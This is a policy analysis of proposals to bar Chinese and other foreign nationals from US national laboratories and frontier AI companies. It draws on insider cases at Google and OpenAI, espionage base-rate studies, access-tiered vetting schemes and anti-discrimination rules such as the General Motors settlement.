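On 13 January 2026, 11 Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to bar Chinese nationals from all the laboratories. In their letter, reproduced in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026) from Senator Tom Cotton's office, they said about 3,200 had been approved for access in fiscal year 2024. They noted that this figure excluded permanent residents and estimated that "likely hundreds, perhaps thousands" more Chinese citizens were at the laboratories.

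Cotton and Senator Mike Lee sent Wright newer figures in a letter dated 23 June, published by Lee's office (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from the January letter and the Senate Intelligence Committee, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Figure | What it counts |
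|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 40,000 | All foreign citizens with access to laboratory premises, information or technology |
| 2023 | More than 8,000 | Chinese and Russian citizens within that total |
| 2024 | About 3,200 | Chinese nationals approved for access, excluding permanent residents |
| 2025 | About 1,900 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals |
| 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments for Chinese nationals |
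| 2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals in formal employment |
| 2025 | More than 5,000 | Times Chinese nationals used shared facilities, in person or remotely |

These figures count different things, so they do not show whether access has grown or fallen. The last one counts uses, and one researcher could account for many. The visits and assignments for 2025 add up to 3,200, which suggests that the 2024 figure may have left out employees as well as permanent residents, but the letters do not explain this. None of the figures separates a physicist who uses a public telescope's data from an engineer who works on unpublished AI methods.

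### The senators' case for a ban

In the January letter, the senators argued that vetting cannot solve the problem because the department's counterintelligence office has too many Chinese nationals to screen and China hides people's links to the Communist Party. They gave no figures for the office's workload. The department recommends allowing 45 days for an indices check, three times as long as Congress has said such reviews should take at the weapons sites. That is consistent with the senators' complaint, but the department may simply be allowing extra time as a precaution.

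More staff would help with the backlog, but would not address the senators' other main argument, that China can force an honest scientist to hand over what she knows. In their June letter, the senators cite China's National Intelligence Law, which they say obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. Article 7 does require citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, "in accordance with law". But Chinese officials would still need a way to enforce that duty against someone in Tennessee, such as a threat to her parents or to her ability to go home safely.

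At the hearing, Lee asked Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer for East Asia, whether the pressure on Chinese nationals at the laboratories could be immense, and she agreed. Senator James Risch said that China does "bad, bad things" to the families of people who give up their Chinese citizenship to become Americans. Neither Puglisi nor Risch estimated how often this happens.

The two arguments lead to different rules. The argument from the intelligence law applies equally to Chinese citizens with green cards and those on visas, while the argument about pressure on relatives can also apply to a naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai. But Cotton told the hearing that he meant only foreign nationals, not citizens "or even a legal permanent resident". The January 2026 letter was less clear, because it counted permanent residents as part of the problem and called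 for a ban on "Chinese nationals" without exempting them.

The senators also argued that the arrangement was unfair. Cotton said that about one in five foreign scientists at the laboratories was Chinese or Russian, while American scientists got no comparable access to laboratories in those countries. Richmond later replied that she had visited Chinese laboratories in 2010. The United States can reasonably bargain for reciprocal access, but reciprocity has little bearing on whether a particular visitor is dangerous.

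Dabbar supported a ban with waivers, so that officials would have to justify each exception. He said the department had found lab employees who were also working for China during his time in office. He also thought the department had later delegated too many approvals to individual laboratories. His evidence supports closer supervision of the laboratories more directly than it supports a ban on everyone from one country.

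### The case for individual review

Nobody working for the department or a laboratory at the time testified at the hearing, so Richmond made much of the case for the existing system. She explained that the laboratories considered a visitor's background, the project, the access involved and the person's partnerships. Disagreements between laboratory leaders and counterintelligence staff could come to her, but she said she had received no worrying cases. That could mean the laboratories handled such cases well, or that they failed to recognise them.

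Her strongest evidence concerned the scientists a ban might drive away. She told the committee that 88 per cent of Chinese graduates were still in the United States after five years, and 81 per cent after ten. Many of the people excluded would therefore probably have spent their careers in America. People who stay may still pass on secrets, but the country loses more by excluding them than by excluding people who would have left.

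Senator Bill Cassidy gave an older example of that loss, a scientist who lost his clearance in America, went to China and helped to build its missile programme. Cassidy did not name him, but the account matches Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who lost his clearance in 1950 and left for China in 1955. Although one case cannot show how often this happens, it does show that refusing access can itself create a security risk.

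A ban on Chinese nationals would also not stop China from recruiting Americans. Richmond said she had received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work in China. She thought scientists who had lost their jobs in the department's recent cuts might be more tempted than she was.

Puglisi partly agreed with both sides. She wanted the government to focus on behaviour and proposed a fast track for foreign researchers who accepted clear rules on collaboration. She thought that "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would benefit China, but said some collaborations were too risky to approve. Her approach would rely on much better information about foreign institutions, which she wanted a new national centre to collect from open sources.

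The directors of the weapons laboratories seem to have accepted the narrower ban. Richmond reported that five laboratory directors, most of them from those laboratories, had told a House committee the week before that they were ready to implement it. Their willingness to accept a ban at weapons sites does not mean they would support one at laboratories that mainly do open science.

### Vetting users of the Genesis Mission

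The dispute became more important for AI in November 2025, when President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Energy Department to build a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and automated agents. The department is to share it with universities and companies.

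The order requires the department to establish "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators, and to make outside partners comply with classification and export-control requirements. It does not define those standards, set a citizenship requirement or require everyone to have a clearance. It also directs the president's science adviser to look for opportunities to work with other countries, which would be hard to reconcile with a rule that admitted only Americans.

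Morgan Lewis' *White House Launches Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that partners may face both export controls and the department's limits on foreign nationals. For example, an AI developer could assign a Chinese engineer on a work visa to a Genesis project. She would probably need the department's approval to use unpublished laboratory data remotely from San Francisco, and she could not enter a non-public weapons facility at Los Alamos without a waiver. Neither restriction would apply to a colleague who was born in China but is now an American citizen, unless the work is classified.

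The department had already begun tightening its procedures. In late 2025, Berkeley Lab told staff that people from countries on the department's sensitive list would need federal approval before visiting or starting a job. In December, Jefferson Lab (2025), a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, warned that similar changes could affect collaborations and events. Another order in February 2026 brought the foreign-access programme under the department's wider intelligence rules and added counterintelligence requirements to contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026).

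The March 2026 access order did not adopt the ban that the senators had requested in January. Outside the weapons sites, the department can still approve Chinese nationals case by case. In March 2025, Lee and Cotton introduced the GATE Act to change this. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it as of June 2026, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office.

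Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a House version that summer. The Washington Free Beacon reported in August that it would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories. The energy secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits to the United States outweighed the risks, and would have to tell Congress within 30 days. The draft text, dated 20 July and published by Harrigan's office (2026), would also end access for people the department has already approved, so a Chinese researcher halfway through a two-year AI project would have to leave unless she received a waiver.

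## Insider cases at Google and OpenAI, and the evidence on foreign ties

The bills to bar Chinese nationals from the laboratories are based on the assumption that citizenship helps predict who will pass on secrets. Clearance adjudicators make a similar assumption about relatives abroad. Recent insider cases at technology companies provide a rough test of both assumptions, and two studies of known spies provide a somewhat better one.

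### Linwei Ding at Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

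Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The files covered the chips, network cards and software that let thousands of processors work together as one supercomputer for training large models. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

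During the same period, Ding was secretly building a second career in China. Around June 2022, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, he was setting up his own AI company there and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year, he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

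The Justice Department credits an FBI investigation and Google's cooperation, but it does not say how the copying was first discovered. Ding was still a Google employee eight months after the last upload, which suggests that the company did not stop the copying while it was happening.

His immigration status is also unclear. When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, the Justice Department described him as a Chinese national living in Newark, California, which would fit either a work visa or a green card. The deemed-export rule would not have applied to him if he had a green card, but on a visa he might have needed a licence to see Google's chip designs, depending on which licence requirement applied to the designs.

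A licence would probably not have prevented the theft, because it would have allowed Google to show Ding the designs he needed for his work, and his crime was to take copies away. If Google had applied before June 2022, officials reviewing his CV could not have found his Chinese companies, because he had no known involvement with them yet. A licence's conditions might have helped more. A technology control plan that limited his access to files and checked his activity could have exposed the uploads, although Google could have run the same checks without a licence.

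As a Chinese national, Ding could not have held a clearance, but Guideline B would have covered his conduct. A business in China raises a concern under condition 7(f), and hiding it from an employer or agency entitled to know raises another under 7(c). A review when he was hired would still have come too early to find the companies, and later checks would have relied largely on Ding to report them himself. A reporting duty would at least have given officials grounds to remove his access once they learned of his second job, before anyone could prove a theft.

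The department describes trial evidence of Ding's business plans but no threat against him or his family. An adjudicator who concentrated on parents in China would have focused on the wrong risk.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan is at a much earlier stage, and he is presumed innocent. The FBI began investigating after OpenAI's security team found a recording device in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices in late September 2026. Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, was arrested on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Mint, citing the Justice Department, reports that he is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

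Prosecutors allege that he wrapped the device in toilet paper and hid it behind a television. They also say that security cameras recorded him near the room several times and that OpenAI's staff found a second device in his unattended bag, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. He had allegedly used a workplace AI tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and people's locations. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse had asked about remote audio recording and encrypting memory cards. Mint adds that searches of his home and devices reportedly found similar components and photographs of another room used for sensitive meetings.

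Alfozan is charged with using or attempting to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years. ABP Live points out that the Justice Department has not accused him of espionage or alleged that Saudi Arabia was involved. The department's announcement nevertheless included a statement from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, about protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". It is unclear whether the device recorded anything, and OpenAI says it has found no sign that Alfozan improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

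Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, told The National that the allegations seemed wholly out of character (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). He objected to the attention paid to his client's origins, saying, "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything." In mid-October, Alfozan was in federal custody awaiting a detention hearing on October 19, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan*.

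The deemed-export rule did not apply to Alfozan's job, because a permanent resident needs no licence. Even if he had been on a visa, the rule would have been a poor safeguard, because it restricts what a company may show a foreign employee, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of trying to record meetings he had no permission to attend.

If he had been a US citizen and his job had required a clearance, Guideline B would have prompted questions about his relatives, money and contacts in Saudi Arabia. Nothing made public so far indicates what the answers would have been. According to his LinkedIn profile, he had lived in California since 2015 and held degrees from two American universities, which an adjudicator would also have seen. Unless evidence of a foreign connection emerges, there is no reason to think a foreign-influence review would have caught him. OpenAI found the device through its own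 security work, and it can search rooms and review camera footage regardless of anyone's citizenship.

The arrest led to calls for tighter vetting of foreign staff. An earlier case in San Francisco suggests that citizenship would be an unreliable basis for it. The San Francisco Examiner's *Two former Twitter employees, Saudi businessman accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* reported that prosecutors charged the two employees in 2019 with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer and Saudi citizen, allegedly looked into more than 6,000 accounts and fled to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed media partnerships in the Middle East. Prosecutors said he received more than $300,000 and created a false invoice to explain part of it, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

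The deemed-export rule could not have applied to Abouammo, and the users' email addresses and phone numbers were not controlled technology in any case. A clearance adjudicator would have treated his payments from a Saudi official as a serious concern, but would first have had to learn of them.

### Birthplace and known spies

Four employees at three companies are too few to show whether foreign ties make spying more likely. The largest attempt to count cases is Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), a study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours immigration. Nowrasteh used court cases, government lists and news reports to find 1,485 people identified as having spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. He then divided the number of spies from each birthplace by the number of residents and temporary visitors from there,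 to estimate the yearly chance that someone would spy and be identified.

More than half of the 1,485 had broken the Arms Export Control Act, and many of those were not spies in the ordinary sense. They included 281 people who supplied buyers in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Nowrasteh therefore also gives figures that exclude the arms cases.

| Birthplace | Identified spies | Yearly chance | Without arms cases | Yearly chance without arms cases |
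|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
| Taiwan | 41 | 1 in 517,000 | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |

On these figures, a foreign-born person was about 5.8 times as likely as a native-born American to become an identified spy, or 4.8 times without the arms cases. A person born in China was about 32 times as likely, or 42 times without the arms cases. Pernik's remark is therefore too strong as a claim about populations, though it is a fair warning about judging an individual.

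The risk from any individual was still tiny. If the yearly rate for people born in China stayed constant, about one in 13,000 would be identified as a spy over 30 years. Engineers at AI companies have access to more worth stealing than most people do, so their rate could be much higher, but Nowrasteh's data cannot show how much higher.

The ratios are also uncertain in both directions. Counting tourists in the population lowers the foreign-born rate, so the rate among immigrants who live and work in the country is probably higher than the table suggests. But investigators find more spies where they look for them. Nowrasteh counted 17 China-born spies up to 2003 and 167 afterwards, a rise that could reflect more spying, more investigation or both. He also warns that prosecutors may ignore spies from friendly countries. His count includes people who were charged but not yet tried.

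His figures for Taiwan are hard to reconcile with a simple division of countries into friends and enemies. People born there were about as likely to be identified as spies as people born in Russia, and slightly more likely when the arms cases are excluded.

Of the 276 people who spied for China, 171 were born there and 65 were born in the United States. Only five of the US-born spies in the whole database were ethnically Chinese, slightly fewer than the ethnic Chinese share of the US-born population would predict. Chinese ancestry alone therefore does not predict spying in these data.

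Nowrasteh concludes that the government should keep excluding likely spies, but the harm from espionage is not large enough to justify a ban on travel and immigration from China. His data end in 2019, before the main AI companies became prominent targets.

The study's greatest weakness for clearance law is that it measures birthplace, not family ties. It counts a naturalised engineer with parents in Shanghai the same as one whose whole family has moved to California, and it counts an American from Ohio with in-laws in Shanghai as native-born.

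### Foreign relatives among American spies

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) comes closest of any study to measuring family ties. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a Pentagon centre that researches personnel security. She used press reports, court records and books to examine 209 American citizens who had committed espionage or related offences. She grouped them by when they started spying and recorded whether they had relatives, contacts or cultural ties abroad.

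| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies in the study | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Naturalised citizens | 15 | 12 | 23 |
| Had foreign relatives | 36 | 18 | 31 |
| Had foreign business ties or acquaintances | 12 | 14 | 39 |
| Had foreign cultural ties | 6 | 11 | 34 |
| Coercion played some part | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Coercion was the only or main motive | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly half of the most recent group had foreign relatives. About a third were naturalised citizens, well above their share of the population. Divided loyalties, meaning commitment to another country or cause, played a part for 17 of the 23 naturalised spies and 13 of the 44 born in the United States. These figures give some support to Guideline B, especially condition 7(b), which covers people who want to help another country.

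Herbig's figures do not show that having relatives abroad makes someone more likely to spy, because she studied only offenders and did not compare them with people who had the same access and did not spy. If half of all cleared linguists had foreign relatives, for example, finding the same proportion among linguists who spied would not suggest that such relatives raise the risk. Her figures also cannot separate the effect of having foreign relatives from that of growing up in another country, because almost every naturalised spy in her latest group had foreign relatives.

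The rise in foreign ties since 1990 has other possible causes. Herbig suggests that travel and communication became easier and that more people with foreign ties held sensitive jobs. She also counted offences such as illegal exports and acting as a foreign agent, which almost by definition involve someone abroad. The numbers are small, and people with missing information are counted as having no ties.

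Her individual cases show how easily spies can escape both tests. Ben-Ami Kadish was born in Connecticut and grew up in British Palestine. He showed an Israeli official about 150 documents from an American arsenal without asking for money. Neither his citizenship nor a rough list of hostile countries would have marked him as a risk.

Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, had an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. He was required to report the relationship, but he changed her name to a man's on the disclosure form.

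In 2008 and 2009 the FBI arrested members of a group that had gathered information for China. Tai Shen Kuo, a naturalised American from Taiwan, bought the information from two men who worked for the Pentagon. One of them, Gregg Bergersen, believed that it was going to Taiwan. Kuo's courier, Yu Xin Kang, was a Chinese intelligence officer with American permanent residency, so the deemed-export rule would have treated her like a citizen. According to Herbig, Kuo and his two sources mainly wanted money. Asking Bergersen about close relatives in China would probably have done little to expose him, but asking about his gambling trips with Kuo might have exposed him.

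The government could test the link between foreign relatives and spying better than any outside researcher. Clearance questionnaires list applicants' relatives abroad, and agencies know which clearance holders they later caught spying. Comparing the two would show whether cleared people with parents in China were more likely to spy than colleagues without them. The comparison would still leave out applicants whom adjudicators refused, who might have been the riskiest.

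### How often spies act under pressure

Adjudicators worry most about loyal people whose relatives a foreign government might threaten. Some historical evidence supports this concern, but most of it is old. In Herbig's study, coercion played a part in 11 of the 209 cases. The two most common forms were threats to relatives in communist Eastern Europe and threats to reveal that someone was gay, so fewer than 11 people may have spied because of pressure on their families. She reports that both methods largely disappeared from the 1990s on, after the Berlin Wall fell and American attitudes to homosexuality changed.

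The strongest evidence against giving so much weight to having parents in Shanghai is that coercion seems to have motivated very few of the caught spies who began after 1979, and it was not a main motive for any of them. This is despite their having every reason to say that someone forced them, since it makes them look less guilty.

The evidence has a serious gap, however, because the study covers only spies and so omits employees who reported a threat or quietly resigned over one. Threats could therefore be much more common than successful coercion. Adjudicators may also have prevented some cases by denying clearances to people with vulnerable relatives. Such denials cannot fully explain the scarcity of coercion cases, because 29 of the 67 spies in the latest group had no clearance when they began, and coercion was not the main motive for any of them either.

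China could also behave differently from the governments in the older cases. It holds power over the relatives of many more people in American technology companies than the Soviet bloc did. The pressure on Chinese families that speakers described at the February 2025 hearing may therefore be a real danger, even though there is little sign of it in the older cases.

Relatives can also matter as recruiters. About 40 per cent of the spies who began after 1990 were recruits, not volunteers, and family or friends had brought in 40 per cent of those recruits, or roughly one in six of the post-1990 spies. Some of these relatives and friends were Americans, so condition 7(e), which covers the people who share an applicant's home, is more relevant than its modest place in Guideline B suggests.

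### Why a real risk factor still marks mostly innocent people

Suppose that having close family in a hostile country made someone five times as likely to spy. The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 people work on frontier AI and 20,000 of them have such relatives. If one in 10,000 people without such relatives spies at some point in their career, and five in 10,000 people with them do, there will be eight spies among the 80,000 without such relatives and ten among the 20,000 with them.

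Barring everyone with relatives in a hostile country would remove ten of the 18 spies, along with 19,990 innocent people. If the companies then hired 20,000 replacements without such relatives, they could expect two of them to be spies, so the ban would reduce the number of spies by eight, from 18 to ten.

Spying is so rare that even a much stronger predictor would pick out mostly innocent people. If having relatives in a hostile country made spying 50 times as likely, the smaller group would contain 100 spies, and 99.5 per cent of its members would still be innocent.

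Now suppose that the companies looked for conduct like Ding's, and that half of the 18 spies and one in 1,000 of the honest staff secretly held a job with a foreign company.

| Invented group | People | Spies | Innocent people for each spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close family in a hostile country | 20,000 | 10 | 1,999 |
| No such family | 80,000 | 8 | 9,999 |
| Secret job with a foreign company | About 109 | 9 | About 11 |

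A secret job is a far better warning sign, and a company could investigate 109 people individually. Most of them would still be innocent, such as an engineer who forgot to mention advising a friend's start-up in Toronto. Companies would also have to find the secret jobs, which is much harder than reading a passport or asking where someone's parents live.

Whether a ban would be worthwhile also depends on how much damage one spy could do. An official who believed that a single stolen model could shift the military balance might accept losing 2,000 innocent engineers to stop each spy. But that official would also have a strong reason to monitor the 80,000 people without relatives in a hostile country, since eight of them are spies too.

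## Vetting by AI companies: proposals and legal limits

An engineer who is a US citizen or green-card holder and does no classified work faces neither a clearance inquiry nor a deemed-export check. Her employer therefore decides whether to ask about a second job, a foreign investor or a brother in Beijing.

The companies' published security frameworks reveal little about how the companies make that decision. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mixture of standards, including NIST SP 800-53, a federal catalogue of security controls. Organisations that follow it are expected to screen people before giving them access, but they decide much of the detail themselves. One company could comply by checking only criminal records, and another by interviewing every applicant's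 former colleagues.

The RAND team also compared five existing sets of standards and guidance with 126 measures that an earlier RAND study had recommended for protecting model weights. The measures without detailed standards included vetting investors and other people with influence over a company. An investor with foreign backing could put pressure on a chief executive, and screening the company's engineers would not reveal it.

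In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo criticised the commitments two developers had made by 2025. Google DeepMind planned a level of protection that Nevo considered too weak against insiders, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. However, public commitments don't cover everything a company does, and OpenAI's security team found the recording device in its conference room.

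### Help with vetting under Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offered AI companies help with vetting a week before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies' options under these partnerships include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence on threats, testing companies' defences and protecting data centres.

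The memorandum doesn't explain that phrase. An agency could check employees' names against intelligence databases, as happens with many foreign staff at the national laboratories. It could instead give advice on the company's own questionnaire, or investigate employees much as it would clearance applicants. Database checks would probably add the most, because a company has no other way to learn what those records contain. They would also be the hardest for an employee to contest if the agency kept its reasons secret.

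The memorandum says only that the partnerships "may" include vetting help, so agencies need not offer it. Companies can also decline it, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain more detail.

On 30 November, eight weeks after the deadline for the partnerships, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. They evidently thought it had not yet done so.

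ClearanceJobs describes a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act that calls for an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft and espionage. The playbook would cover insider threats and clearance adjudications, among other topics, and the Director of National Intelligence would have to consult AI developers. ClearanceJobs concludes that AI security and clearance policy are converging, which is plausible for its hypothetical example, a government programme that builds AI in secure facilities. But the playbook would not by itself require a company's commercial staff to hold clearances.

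### Vetting that depends on access

Government agencies grade positions by how much damage the person holding them could do, and investigate people in more sensitive positions more thoroughly. In their Just Security article on foreign AI staff, Khawam and Schnabel propose that companies do the same as part of their technology control plans.

| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| No special access (most staff) | Immigration status and a check against government lists |
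| Queries unreleased models, or tests them for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A review of substantive contacts with certain countries |
| Can move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A review adapted from SEAD 4, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

The contacts review comes from the ITAR. For the few people who can move model weights, the company would consider factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Khawam and Schnabel want the outcome to depend on a person's contacts and conduct, and they oppose presuming that every foreign national is a risk.

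A contacts review could cover many more people than expected. Engineers at AI companies probably use unreleased models for everyday programming, so reviewing everyone who can query one might include most of the technical staff. A company could shrink the group by giving most engineers a version that refuses dangerous requests and limiting the unrestricted version to a few testers.

The scheme is also written for foreign-person employees, which leaves out green-card holders and naturalised citizens. But the damage someone could do with a copy of the weights doesn't depend on their citizenship. If access is the reason for the review, a company should apply it to everyone who can copy the weights, including US-born employees. The review would then catch people like Ahmad Abouammo, the American convicted over his work for Saudi Arabia while at Twitter, at least if they answered truthfully or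 left some trace of the payments they received.

A company would be a weaker adjudicator than the government. It cannot see intelligence files, it has a commercial interest in keeping a star researcher, and its employees have no equivalent of a hearing before a DOHA judge. Khawam and Schnabel do not propose an appeal for employees who fail the review.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), published in May, is a more technical plan. The name refers to Security Level 5, RAND's benchmark for protecting AI systems from the most capable foreign states. According to Just Security, the standard also proposes vetting, monitoring and access controls that increase with a person's access. It is a first draft, version 0.1, and vetting is only one part of a document with ten families of controls. Thiergart marks places where private measures may be insufficient and the government may have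 to become involved. Vetting against foreign intelligence services seems an obvious candidate for government involvement.

### Precedents in transport and nuclear power

Nevo would have the government design the checks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, would work with DCSA on screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. Nevo wants the process not to slow hiring too much, and expects it may need exemptions from employment law. IFP has separately recommended that the government help those who build, operate and use advanced AI data centres with personnel screening and other security work.

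Nevo uses nuclear power as a precedent. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require plant operators to investigate anyone who will have unescorted access to the protected areas of a reactor site. The operator checks the person's identity, employment, credit and criminal history, and arranges a psychological assessment. Someone who fails can ask for an impartial review within the company. An AI company might run similar checks, but for nuclear plants a federal regulation requires the checks and sets their content.

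Mitch and colleagues suggest a lighter model, in which the government would vet AI staff through programmes like those that already screen transport workers. Those programmes mainly check criminal records, immigration status and possible links to terrorism. Agencies could probably extend them to AI companies fairly quickly, but such checks would not have flagged Linwei Ding's secret businesses.

The RAND team lists this idea under voluntary cooperation. It expects that approach to provide the least security of the four it compares, with little burden on industry. Government-enforced standards would provide the most security, but would require an act of Congress and impose the highest costs. RAND does not choose between them, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers believe frontier AI could become.

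Both proposals would also give security clearances to more company staff so that they can receive classified warnings. Mitch and colleagues note that cleared employees could not freely share these warnings with coworkers and would need access to a secure facility. They suggest that agencies could also write declassified summaries, which foreign engineers could read.

### Foreign researchers and the people who can copy the weights

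The main argument against excluding foreign staff is that American AI depends on them. Roughly 70 per cent of leading researchers were born or educated abroad, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Just Security also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had taken their first degrees in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. The tracker also found that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions.

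These figures show how damaging a broad ban could be, but they do not measure whom it would cover, because a researcher with a degree from Beijing may now be an American citizen. Conference papers are also an imperfect guide to staff at companies that increasingly keep their methods secret, and the companies do not publish their own figures. The 72 per cent figure presumably covers only researchers in the tracker's sample, since many people with Chinese degrees work on AI in China.

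Khawam and Schnabel add that China would benefit from the researchers America turned away. China recruits through programmes such as Qiming, and has tried to attract leading researchers who have no ties to the country. The stay rates Geraldine Richmond gave the Senate support this point.

A supporter of restrictions could reply that very few employees can copy the weights of an unreleased model. A company could limit that access to people who pass a demanding review and still employ thousands of foreign researchers. This answers much of the talent argument if the review applies only to those few jobs, but it may spread to others because the researchers who understand a model best often need close access to it. An ambitious scientist who expects to be kept away from the most important work may prefer to go elsewhere. Nobody has published how many employees at each company can copy the weights,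 so outsiders cannot tell how much harm even a narrow rule would do.

### Calls to restrict foreign staff

Some critics worry about leaks of information other than model weights. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. According to Mint, she argues that a spy can learn a great deal without stealing a model, from what a company is working on and who its partners and rivals are.

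This is a fair objection to schemes that grade staff only by their access to models. Alfozan allegedly hid his device in a room where executives talked, and an assistant who arranges meetings may know more about a company's plans than an engineer who trains its models. But the objection is a weak reason to focus on foreigners, because thousands of American employees hear the same conversations. A deep review of everyone who knows something useful would cover most of the company.

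Kremer has also called for scrutiny of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, over reported contacts with an executive at a customer in Singapore. Nvidia said the dealings were ordinary and involved no sensitive information. Guideline B would cover a chief executive's contacts, but a ban on foreign employees would not.

The most sweeping idea, which The Information attributed to administration officials, is to bar foreign employees from frontier models altogether. It would be simple to enforce, but a company that adopted it without a government order would first have to consider employment law.

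### The General Motors settlement

In April 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties over how it had checked workers for export compliance. The Justice Department found that until at least September 2021 the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment.

Once a worker had proved that she was a permanent resident, General Motors had no reason under export law to ask for her passport, because the law does not distinguish between permanent residents by nationality.

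From at least July 2019 until May 2021, General Motors also combined its export check with Form I-9, which every employer uses to verify a new worker's permission to work. Workers may choose which of the acceptable documents to show for that form, and some of these don't indicate citizenship. By merging the two checks, the company demanded specific documents that the form does not require. JURIST's *DOJ reaches $365,000 settlement with General Motors in discrimination dispute* (2023) quotes the department's view that there was "reasonable cause to believe" the company had engaged in a pattern of unfair documentary practices.

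General Motors also agreed to separate the two checks, train its staff and accept monitoring. The penalty was small for a car maker. Because the case ended in a settlement, no judge ruled on the department's reasoning, but the case shows that the department does not accept fear of breaking export law as a defence to discrimination.

The Justice Department published a fact sheet for employers at the same time. Under the revised version, *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a company may ask for proof of citizenship or immigration status when it needs to know whether a licence might be necessary. The company should ask only people whose jobs involve controlled items, explain why it is asking, and store the documents apart from the I-9 records. It should not restrict a job advertisement to citizens on the grounds that the work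 involves controlled technology.

This advice is harder for an AI company to follow than for a car maker, which knows which drawings are controlled. If an internal model might produce controlled technology, everyone who uses it arguably has a job that involves controlled items. The company could be accused of asking too widely if it demanded status documents from all of them, but it could make an unlicensed release if it asked nobody. Limiting the dangerous tests to a small team makes the questions easier to justify. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic created an unusual exception, because for two weeks the company had a legal reason to know the status of every employee who used the two models.

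### Which workers the discrimination laws protect

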